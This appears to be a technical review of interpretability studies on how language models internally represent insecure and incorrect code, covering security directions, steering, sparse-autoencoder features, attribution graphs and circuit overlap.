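A stricter version of the first test would use the harmless sentence as the unmatched text. The flawed code should be closer to the sentence that describes the flaw, and the repaired code should be closer to the harmless one. The expected difference is small, so detecting it would take many such pairs. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by subtracting the hidden states for secure code from those for insecure code. This cancels most of what the two share and leaves a single direction to test on prose.

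## Directions for insecure and incorrect code

Code can be flawed because an attacker can exploit it or because it gives the wrong answer. A model might represent these flaws as one concept or as two unrelated ones. Subtracting hidden states can help determine which, and could also show whether a flaw in code and a prose description of that flaw share a direction.

### Subtracting one average from another

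Suppose a researcher has a set $D_+$ of texts with a concept and a set $D_-$ of texts without it. The difference-in-means direction at some layer is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state for text $x$. Whatever is equally strong on average in both sets cancels out. Take again the login code whose hidden state has strength 1 for the SQL injection flaw. If the repaired code differs only in having nothing for the flaw, the subtraction leaves the flaw alone. But the repair also adds a placeholder, `%s`. If the repaired code has strength 1 for placeholders, the direction points towards the flaw and equally strongly away from placeholders. More pairs won't fix this if every repair uses a placeholder.

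To score a new text, the researcher measures how far its hidden state points along the direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Unlike an SAE feature, a concept direction has a label from the start, but the label may be wrong. Subtraction always produces some vector, even if the two sets don't differ in any interesting way. A direction is evidence of a concept only if it separates texts that the researcher did not use to compute it.

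### A direction for secure code

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, computed such directions for security in open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They used a synthetic dataset with over 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets in each of Python, C++ and Java. In one pair, a program lists the files in a folder that the user names:

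```python
# insecure
command = "ls " + user_input
os.system(command)

# secure
command = ["ls", user_input]
subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True)
```

In the insecure version, a user can add a second command after the folder name, and the computer will run it. The secure version passes the user's text separately, much like the repaired database query.

Wendlinger and colleagues put a secure and an insecure snippet into one prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and asked the model which one it would choose. The example prompt they print doesn't mention security. They then added the answer "(A)" to one copy of the prompt and "(B)" to another, recorded the hidden state at each answer, and subtracted the state for the insecure choice from the state for the secure one. The secure snippet was (A) in about half the prompts, so the effect of the letters cancelled out. Using more than about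 50 pairs hardly changed the resulting direction.

This differs from comparing secure code with insecure code, because both copies of the prompt contain both snippets. The direction represents the choice of the secure snippet, so it may partly mean "this is the better answer". It also seems to respond to code outside the multiple-choice format, though the evidence is a single example with two functions for storing passwords. The tokens that matched the direction best were in the secure function, and those that matched it worst were in the insecure one.

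The table gives cosine similarities between the directions at layer 15. The "correctness" direction comes from Python programs in which Wendlinger and colleagues had introduced subtle bugs, and the "hallucination" direction is for made-up answers in ordinary text.

| Model | Security: Python and C++ | Security: Python and Java | Security and correctness | Security and hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
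| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| CodeLlama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 | not tested |

The security directions for different programming languages are similar, but some of this similarity probably comes from the dataset they share. Wendlinger and colleagues also computed Python security directions from two other datasets. The three Python directions had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder2, but only 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 values are lower than the model's similarity of 0.85 between the Python and C++ directions from the same dataset.

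The low figure for Java is less worrying given that, in Llama 3.1, Python and Java are about as similar as the two least similar Python datasets. Wendlinger and colleagues suspect that the Java pairs are noisier because the secure and insecure versions differ in length by 159 characters on average.

### What a cosine near zero means

If the cosine between two directions is zero, moving a hidden state along one doesn't change its score on the other. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions have a cosine near zero. Llama 3.1's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions of that length is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The cosine of 0.02 between the security and correctness directions is therefore about what chance would give. It should be well above zero if the model treated secure code as a kind of correct code, and well below zero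 if it treated the two as opposites.

In Llama 3.1, "insecure" and "incorrect" seem to be separate concepts, since the cosine similarity between the security and correctness directions is 0.02. The two directions come from different datasets, which would lower their similarity even if the concepts were the same. But changing the dataset alone still left a cosine of at least 0.58, so the data can't account for most of the drop.

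The directions for insecure and incorrect code overlap more in the models trained for code. In DeepSeek, their cosine similarity is 0.44, so about a fifth of one direction's squared length lies along the other ($0.44^2 \approx 0.19$). Training on code may teach a model that careless programs tend to be both wrong and unsafe, though the models differ in other ways too. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary also has separate features for code errors (1M/1013764) and unsafe code.

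Two directions can be made of the same parts and still have a cosine of zero. This would happen if the security direction had strength 1 for both "careful programming" and "extra checks", while the correctness direction had strength 1 for "careful programming" and −1 for "extra checks". An SAE could reveal the shared parts by showing which features each direction contains, but Wendlinger and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

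The hallucination direction is the only one in the table that comes from ordinary text. Researchers built it with the same multiple-choice format, and it points towards the made-up answer. Its cosines with the security direction are negative and small, but well beyond what random directions would give. A simple explanation is that the security direction partly represents "good answer" and the hallucination direction partly represents "bad answer". This would link code and prose, but the link would have little to do with security.

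### Kinds of vulnerability

Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether a model distinguishes between kinds of vulnerability. They divided insecure snippets into four groups: unsafe use of `eval()`, which runs text as code; unsafe loading of stored data; memory errors; and missing checks on input. They reduced Llama 3.1's hidden states to two dimensions and trained a simple classifier to name the group. Its F1 score rose from about 0.4 in the first layers to 0.72 at layer 14. From plots of the same data, they conclude that these distinctions emerge at around layers 20 to 25, later than the general distinction between secure and insecure code. But the classifier scored only 0.44 to 0.48 at those layers.

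Snippets in the first group contain the word `eval`, and memory errors occur mostly in C and C++, so the classifier may have relied on function names or the programming language. Comparing each snippet with its repaired version, as in the main experiment, would remove much of these differences.

### Steering with the security direction

Adding the direction to a model's hidden state while it writes code should make the code more secure. In one example, Llama 3.1 completed a web program that saves an order in a database. It used placeholders in the SQL command when the direction was added, but when the direction was subtracted, it put the user's text directly into the command, which allows SQL injection.

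The average effect was smaller than this example suggests. Wendlinger and colleagues used 91 programming tasks and measured how often each model's code both worked and passed automatic security checks. Adding the Python direction raised this rate from 49.7% to 52.9% in Llama 3.1 and from 52.8% to 60.3% in DeepSeek. Subtracting it lowered DeepSeek's rate to 47.3%, as expected, but left Llama 3.1 at 50.6%, slightly above where it started. Random directions of the same length left Llama 3.1 at 49.0%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the improvement.

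The same Python direction helped on a benchmark of Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript, where Llama 3.1's share rose from 13.6% to 16.8%. This supports the cosine results, since the direction affected what the model wrote in more than one language. But the gains are modest, and the averages don't show how much each language contributed.

Wendlinger and colleagues tried one prompt outside programming. They asked Llama 3.1 what to consider when planning an event in one's hometown, and added the direction at three times the usual strength. The answer included advice to make sure the location was safe and complied with local regulations. When they subtracted the direction, the answer covered capacity, accessibility and amenities instead. The effect was weaker at lower strengths.

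This tests prose output, which the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet did not report for its unsafe code feature. But it is a single answer, and "safe" is a common description of a venue. If the effect is real, it suggests that the direction includes safety in a broad sense. Wendlinger and colleagues did not measure how sentences about vulnerabilities score on the direction, so the result does not show that it responds to a sentence about SQL injection.

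### Features for correct and incorrect programs

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* studies correctness with SAE features in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Each prompt contained an English problem description, three Python test cases and the comment `# Solution:`. The researchers recorded the features at the end of the prompt, let the model write a program, and ran the tests to check whether the program was correct.

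The features were therefore active before there was any code to judge, so they can at most predict bugs. Claude's code error feature, by contrast, fires on bugs already in the text. A feature that responds to difficult problems would predict bugs well without representing errors.

To find features that predict failure, the researchers compared each feature's average strength before wrong programs with its average before right ones, and divided by the uncertainty in that difference:

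$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{wrong}}/N_{\text{wrong}} + \sigma^2_{\text{right}}/N_{\text{right}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's nonzero strengths, and $N$ is the number of programs. For steering, the researchers ignored strength and looked for features that were active more often in one group than in the other. The best candidate for steering towards correct code was active 22 percentage points more often in correct cases than in incorrect ones, far below the 100 points that perfect separation would give.

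Before applying either measure, the researchers discarded every feature that fired on more than 2% of a general text sample. This filter removes features for common language patterns, but it could also remove a broad feature that responds to mistakes in both code and everyday English.

The best feature for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821, and the researchers suggest using it as an alarm. The score is less impressive than it looks. If $p$ is the share of alarms that are right and $r$ the share of wrong programs that set one off, then

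$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a detector that flagged every answer as incorrect would have a precision of about 0.70 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of about 0.82. The feature's F1 score was no higher. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a measure that does not reward flagging everything, was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study's features seemed better at detecting wrong code than correct code mostly because of how often Gemma fails. The study reports this asymmetry because the best feature for predicting success had an F1 score of only 0.504. But always predicting success would score about 0.46, so this feature beat its baseline by more than the best feature for predicting failure did. The two features also had similar AUROC scores.

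Steering towards correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones. In a set of 100 programs, about 70 of which were wrong before steering, that is roughly three repairs and four new failures. The researchers therefore recommend steering only when the detector predicts an error, but a detector that flags almost every program would protect few of the correct ones.

They also removed the steering direction from the model entirely by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. The model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The direction therefore matters for writing code, but it may not be specific to correct code, since removing a direction the model needs to write any code would have the same effect.

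### Test cases and problem descriptions

Each prompt in this study contains both prose and code. Steering towards correct code increased the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, while steering with the feature for incorrect code reduced it by 12.7 points. The share on the English description fell by less than 8 points in both cases. The researchers conclude that successful programming depends more on the test cases than on the description, and advise users to provide good examples.

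The feature may work mainly through the code in the prompt. But attention shows only where the model takes information from, not how much that information matters, so removing the description from some prompts and the tests from others would be a better check. The feature for incorrect code is also a poor comparison, because steering with it made the model repeat the number 8.

The features kept some of their effect after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Steering with the same feature fixed 2.93% of the tuned model's wrong programs. The F1 score for predicting failure was 0.772, but always predicting failure would score about 0.76, because the tuned model solved 38.4% of the problems. The steering result is therefore better evidence that the two models share a direction.

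### Finding bugs in Java

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) looked for bugs in existing code. They ran buggy Java functions and their repaired versions through GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and selected the SAE features whose activations differed most between the two versions. They then used those features in a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees, to label other functions as buggy or not.

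The best F1 scores were 0.89 on a collection of recent bugs from GitHub, 0.76 on an older collection of real bugs, and 0.67 on bugs that researchers had inserted by hand. Half the functions in each dataset were buggy, so calling every function buggy would also score 0.67. The highest score comes from the smallest dataset, which has 90 bugs. Its test set, a fifth of the data, has only about 36 functions, so each mistake lowers accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

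Melo and colleagues caution that their features may reflect superficial patterns in the text. For example, one feature from GPT-2 Small is strongly active where a buggy function joins the parts of a web address, but the repaired function also joins them. The better scores are still interesting because the features came from models that had no special training for this task. But the study tested only Java functions, so it provides no evidence about other programming languages or prose.

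### How much the correctness direction depends on the method

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, give the strongest reason to doubt that models have a single direction for correct code. Earlier work had used such a direction to pick the correct program out of four candidates, and succeeded 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether these results reflected a stable property of the models or just how researchers had extracted the direction.

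The researchers tried 576 combinations of method, data and model. They computed directions by difference in means or by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the training pairs vary most. They used the hidden state at the last token or averaged it over the whole program. They also varied the prompt wording, the source of the training pairs and the benchmark, and used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

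Difference in means generally beat principal component analysis, but no combination of choices was best on every benchmark. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, averaging over the program gave a difference-in-means direction a success rate of 71% to 77%, compared with 48% to 54% for using the last token. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, using the last token worked better, with a success rate of 65% to 75%, compared with 50% to 64% for averaging.

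The source of the training pairs also affected accuracy. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% when the pairs came from that benchmark, 35% when they came from another set of Python problems, and 22%, about chance, when a language model had made them up. On HumanEval the drop was smaller, from 50% to 43% and 42%. If a direction for correctness can fail to carry over from one set of programming problems to another, there is little reason to assume it carries over to prose.

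### Pairs that differ only in the fault

The programs in each training pair may have differed in too many ways besides correctness. In most pairs, the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one was a language model's failed attempt, so the two could differ in variable names, structure and algorithm as well as in the fault. A direction derived from such pairs might distinguish the benchmark's style from a language model's.

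Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made cleaner pairs by introducing one small fault into a correct program, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`. They ran the tests to confirm that each altered program failed. This produced 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

The resulting directions were good at distinguishing new pairs of the same kind. They picked the correct program 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, where guessing would give 50%. But on the original task of choosing among four candidates, they did worse than the directions from messy pairs:

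| Training pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions and failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Correct solutions and copies with one fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Some of the drop on BigCodeBench came from choosing the wrong layer. With the best layer for each, the figures were 36.8% and 61.6%, still a large gap. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with different names and structure but the same fault, made almost no difference.

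Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of it is a different task from judging whether an independent attempt is correct. A single altered symbol may look odd in code that is otherwise well written, and a direction for that oddness would not help with a program that is wrong throughout. The messy pairs may also have scored well partly because of their style, if the correct candidate was again the benchmark's own solution.

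Comparing code with prose still requires matched pairs, but good results on them alone don't show that a direction represents the concept in general. The direction also has to work on texts that someone else wrote for another purpose.

### The jobs that variables do

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied a concept that has nothing to do with flaws, but they used more careful controls than most of the work on errors. They looked at the role a variable plays in a program. A "stepper" moves through predictable values, such as 1, 2, 3. A "gatherer" accumulates a total. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, like `lowest` in this loop:

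```python
lowest = prices[0]
for price in prices:
    if price < lowest:
        lowest = price
```

Researchers in the psychology of programming had defined eleven such roles long before language models existed. Vasson and colleagues labelled variables in 126,926 files and trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of five models. They also tested individual SAE features on the same examples.

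The probes detected the roles with an AUROC of about 0.91 on matched examples, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for single features. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the probes' scores by less than two percentage points, so the probes did not depend much on names like `lowest`. Scores varied by programming language. For steppers, the score was 0.97 in Python but 0.68 in JavaScript.

In a harder test, they edited the code so that the variable lost its role. Probes on the full hidden states ranked the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 62% to 71% for single features. Probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions did so 74% to 78% of the time, so the SAEs had discarded some of the relevant information. When the task was a yes or no classification, even the probes on the full hidden states classified about 70% of the edited variables as having their old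 role.

Vasson and colleagues show several of these features firing on both code and prose. One feature in a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, labelled "highest or lowest extremes", fires on a loop that finds a minimum and on a sentence about finding "the lowest fares all on one site". It seems to respond to the topic of extremes and not to a variable's role of keeping the best value. When the edits removed that role from the code, the feature's AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance, so in code it reaches only the "same topic" grade. Vasson and colleagues took the prose examples from a public website of feature activations and present them as illustrations, without matched sentences for comparison.

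They also gave twelve models a program and an English definition of a role, and asked whether a certain variable had that role. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, was right 72.1% of the time after seeing eight worked examples, while the smallest was close to the 50% expected from guessing. So some models can partly connect the English definition with the behaviour of code. But the experiment recorded only the models' answers, not whether the definition and the code activated the same direction.

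Steering was no more precise than in the studies of correctness. Removing a role's direction from the largest model steered eliminated the role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Random features did about as well on the tests.

### A security direction from prose

The evidence for a concept shared across programming languages is strongest for security. The security directions computed from Python, C++ and Java code are similar, and the Python direction has some effect on code in several languages. The studies of correctness compared programs within a single language. None of the security or correctness studies computed a direction from sentences about flaws, or measured how such sentences score on a direction computed from code.

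The comparison would be easy to run on an open model. A researcher could write a few hundred pairs of sentences like the two about the login page, one describing a flaw and the other a safe design, and compute a security direction from the model's hidden states on them. The researcher could then report the cosine between this direction and the one from code in the same table as the cosines between programming languages.

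The baseline for that figure would be the similarity between different datasets of code. In StarCoder2, a cosine of 0.9 would make prose and code about as similar as two sets of Python snippets. In Llama 3.1, even a cosine of 0.6 would match that of some pairs of Python datasets. A cosine near zero would suggest separate concepts, as it does for security and correctness.

An intermediate cosine between the code and prose directions would not rule out a shared concept. Suppose the code direction combines the flaw and joining strings, each with strength 1, while the prose direction combines the flaw and talk of attackers, also each with strength 1. Their cosine is 0.5, but the code direction would still give the flawed sentence a higher score than the safe one because both directions contain the flaw. Researchers should therefore also score sentences on the code direction and code on the prose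 direction.

The multiple-choice format would work poorly here, because both directions could encode "this is the better answer" and look similar for that reason alone. Reading the hidden state at the end of each text would avoid this problem. The sentences should also describe the flaws in varied ways, and some should come from real bug reports, since a direction that works only on neatly matched pairs may not reflect how people actually write.

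## Attribution graphs: whether shared features do the same work

A feature can fire on both code and prose but matter in only one of them. It might determine a model's answer about a flawed program but have no effect when the model reads a sentence about the same flaw. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests this is common. It found 22 features in Google's Gemma 3 that turned up in all four of its searches for features involved in translation. Only one behaved as expected, improving translations when amplified and making them clearly worse when removed. Gemma 2 also had only one such feature.

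An attribution graph maps how features contributed to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Comparing the graph for a flaw in code with the graph for the same flaw in prose could show whether a shared feature plays the same role in both.

### How researchers build a graph

An SAE rebuilds the same vector that it receives, so its features show what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

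$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

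Replacing every feed-forward layer with the transcoder's predictions gives a model made of features, but it only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze attention by recording how much each token draws on each earlier token and holding those amounts fixed.

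With attention and the normalization steps frozen, each feature's effect on a later feature is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's token and layer to the target's. In a cross-layer transcoder, the edge is the sum of such terms over all the layers that the source writes to.

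Take the login code with the SQL injection flaw. Suppose a feature for text from a visitor fires with strength 2 on `password`, and a feature for injection reads from the end of the line. Let the vectors have only two numbers, with $d_s = (1, 0.5)$ and $e_t = (1.5, -1)$, and let attention carry over 40% of the source's vector without turning it. The edge is then

$$2 \times 0.4 \times (1 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 1) = 0.8$$

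The target's total input is the sum of its edges. If a feature for joining strings adds 0.9, error nodes add 0.3 and the other edges add 0.8, the total is 2.0. This exceeds the injection feature's threshold of 1.5, so the feature fires. Without the joined strings, the total would be 1.1 and the feature would stay off. The graph would show that the feature depends on both parts of the flaw, though the 15% of its input that comes from error nodes would remain unexplained.

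A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people then group similar ones by hand.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model might reach the same output in another way. Researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

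Freezing attention is a serious limitation for code. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Recognizing an injection flaw requires connecting a variable to the place where a visitor's text entered it, and the model probably relies heavily on attention to do this. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) found that some attention heads, the individual units of an attention layer, link variables in both JavaScript and Python. It tested natural language only after training the model further on sentences with pronouns, so it doesn't show that the same heads handled both code and natural language before that training.

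### The same features in three languages

The clearest evidence that shared features do the same work comes from human languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one case study, the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word.

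Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in the parts of the graphs they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So even though the prompts had the same meaning, only half of the features that fired in all three languages were among the most influential in all three. These counts overstate the difference somewhat, since a feature just below the pruning cut-off in one graph counts as absent.

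The researchers then swapped features between prompts. When they suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

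These swaps are close to what the "same effect" grade requires for code and prose. The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong activations, six times those in the synonym prompt. But in every language it began to work at about four times the synonym prompt's activations, which suggests that the features fit into the French and Chinese computations about as well as into the English one.

To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. For two sets of features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

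$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

so if 100 features fire on at least one text and 60 of them fire on both, the overlap is 0.6. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were shared the most, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did. Researchers could run the same test on functions and their English descriptions. However, a high score could come from a shared topic, so it would need repaired code as a further control.

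Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern in small models they trained. Features in the middle layers fired across five languages, while features in the early and late layers were more language-specific. The pattern also appeared in a model trained on four languages without English, so it doesn't require one dominant language. This makes it more plausible that code and prose could share features without the model translating code into English, though nobody has tested that with these models.

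### An addition feature in unlike contexts

Translations have the same purpose, so a model handling them alike is not very surprising. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that works in texts with little in common. It appeared in the graph for 36 + 59, where it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and leads to an answer ending in 5.

The same feature fires in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement starts at minute 6, earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model has to predict when this one ends. The feature also fires in academic citations, where the addition is not written out. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

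The graph for the citation contained five features recognizable from the simple arithmetic graphs, along with features for when the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that the feature does the same work in both contexts, because it fires in both, has a similar place in both graphs, and has a predictable effect when changed.

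The paper's closest example to code is the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, a line a programmer might write to test a program. The model correctly continues with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards producing "9", but they also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues don't compare this graph with one for the same calculation in words, and they don't compare code with prose in any of the paper's other graphs.

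The published examples are also skewed towards cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Two studies from autumn 2026 compare formal notation with ordinary words more systematically, though they examine neurons or connections instead of features. Both look for a circuit, the parts of a model that matter most for a task.

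In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models problems such as "44 + 22 =" and their equivalents in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they estimated which 1% of neurons most affected the answer, and treated those neurons as the format's circuit. The average overlap with the circuit for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

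The median model solved 87.4% of the problems when they were written in digits but only 36.4% when they were written in English. The shared part of the circuit seems to matter, since models with more overlap did better in English, and a model that hardly used its digit circuit on a worded problem almost always got it wrong. Little overlap between code and prose might likewise mean that the model handles one of them badly, so a fair comparison should use prompts that the model answers correctly in both forms.

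Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also found similar circuits for sums written in digits and in words. The circuit differed more when they changed the task, asking a model to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it.

They also measured whether the circuit for one task can perform another. They keep only the connections in the circuit from task B while the model works on task A, and replace the rest with values from an altered prompt that has a different answer. The score, called faithfulness, is

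$$F = \frac{m_{B} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. If the full model scores 4, the altered prompt scores −4, and the model with only B's circuit scores 2, then $F$ is 6/8, or 0.75. Some circuits with little overlap still had substantial faithfulness on each other's tasks, perhaps because a few important connections did much of the work. Kisako and colleagues conclude that low overlap does not necessarily mean that two mechanisms are independent.

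High overlap can also be misleading. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for different tasks in Gemma 2 models had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 under one common method, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for identifying a person in a sentence were identical. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of a single task. One study counts model components and the other counts connections, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, an overlap of 0.6 between code and prose would mean little without the same method's scores for unrelated tasks and for variants of the same task.

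### CodeCircuit compares the shapes of graphs

The main study of attribution graphs for code correctness is *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether the graph for a line of code can be used to detect that the line is wrong, without running the program. The earlier SAE study of correctness in Gemma 2 tested something similar with single features.

He and colleagues had the two-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 solve MBPP programming tasks in Python and translated versions in Java and C++. They built an attribution graph for each line of code, using a separate transcoder for each layer, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the line was correct. The data covered 1,447 lines of Python, 3,126 of Java and 3,423 of C++. Between 18% and 38% of the lines were wrong, depending on the language.

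They then reduced each graph to a list of statistics, including the number of active features, the influence of error nodes, the number of features kept from each layer, and how densely the nodes were connected. They trained a classifier made of decision trees to predict from these statistics whether the line was correct. The table shows the classifier's AUROC. The last column gives the best result from eight other methods, which used the model's confidence or how its hidden states changed.

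| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Java | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| C++ | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Within one language, the classifier clearly beats the other methods, but it is still far from usable for detecting wrong lines. If it were set to catch 95% of the wrong lines in Python, it would also flag 78% of the correct ones.

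The labels may inflate the classifier's scores. GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong, so wrong lines tend to come late in a program. Later lines have more text before them and therefore more active features, so the classifier could do fairly well by detecting a line's position. Its AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer, which fits this explanation, though longer programs may also give it more information. None of the other methods used the line number alone, which would have been a simple check.

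Transfer between programming languages is weak. He et al. call it robust because the classifier always beat one baseline, the model's confidence in its most likely token. In C++, however, the classifier did no better than the best other method in the table. The largest gain is from Python to Java, where the AUROC is 0.62.

Even strong transfer would not show that the same concepts recur, because the statistics don't include which features are in the graph. Any graph with 40 nodes and 120 edges has a density of $120/(40 \times 39)$, or about 0.08, whatever its features represent. A Python graph full of features for loops and a Java graph full of features for punctuation could give the classifier identical statistics. Conversely, one error feature could play the same role in two graphs of very different shapes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), whose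 method CodeCircuit follows, acknowledges that it looks for the "structural fingerprints" of circuits and doesn't observe the circuits directly.

CodeCircuit does intervene on a particular feature. Gemma wrote a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. One line set `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, so the loop could run forever. CodeCircuit traces the mistake to a feature it describes as a "greedy matching" heuristic. With that feature set to zero, Gemma wrote the correct line.

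This is one example, and they don't report whether suppressing an unrelated feature would also have changed the line. They mention other corrections from amplifying features but give no success rate. They also didn't test the feature on another programming language or on an English description of the algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether the feature is shared.

### Separate components for the same task

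A model could also use different parts to do the same task in code and prose. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found something similar in three models that accept both images and text. They created five pairs of matching tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list. On average, the circuits for the image and text versions of a task shared only 18% of their components.

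After correcting for chance, the overlap between the two circuits was close to zero where the model processed the picture or list, 12% where it processed the question, and 38% where it produced the answer. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped the corresponding parts of the two circuits. Swapping the parts for the question or the answer made little difference, so different components performed equivalent functions there, but swapping the parts for the picture or list hurt performance badly.

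The models represented the pictures in a way that resembled the text only in later layers, too late to help much of the computation. When Nikankin and colleagues copied those later representations back into earlier layers, the models became more accurate on pictures, and the gap between pictures and text shrank by about a third.

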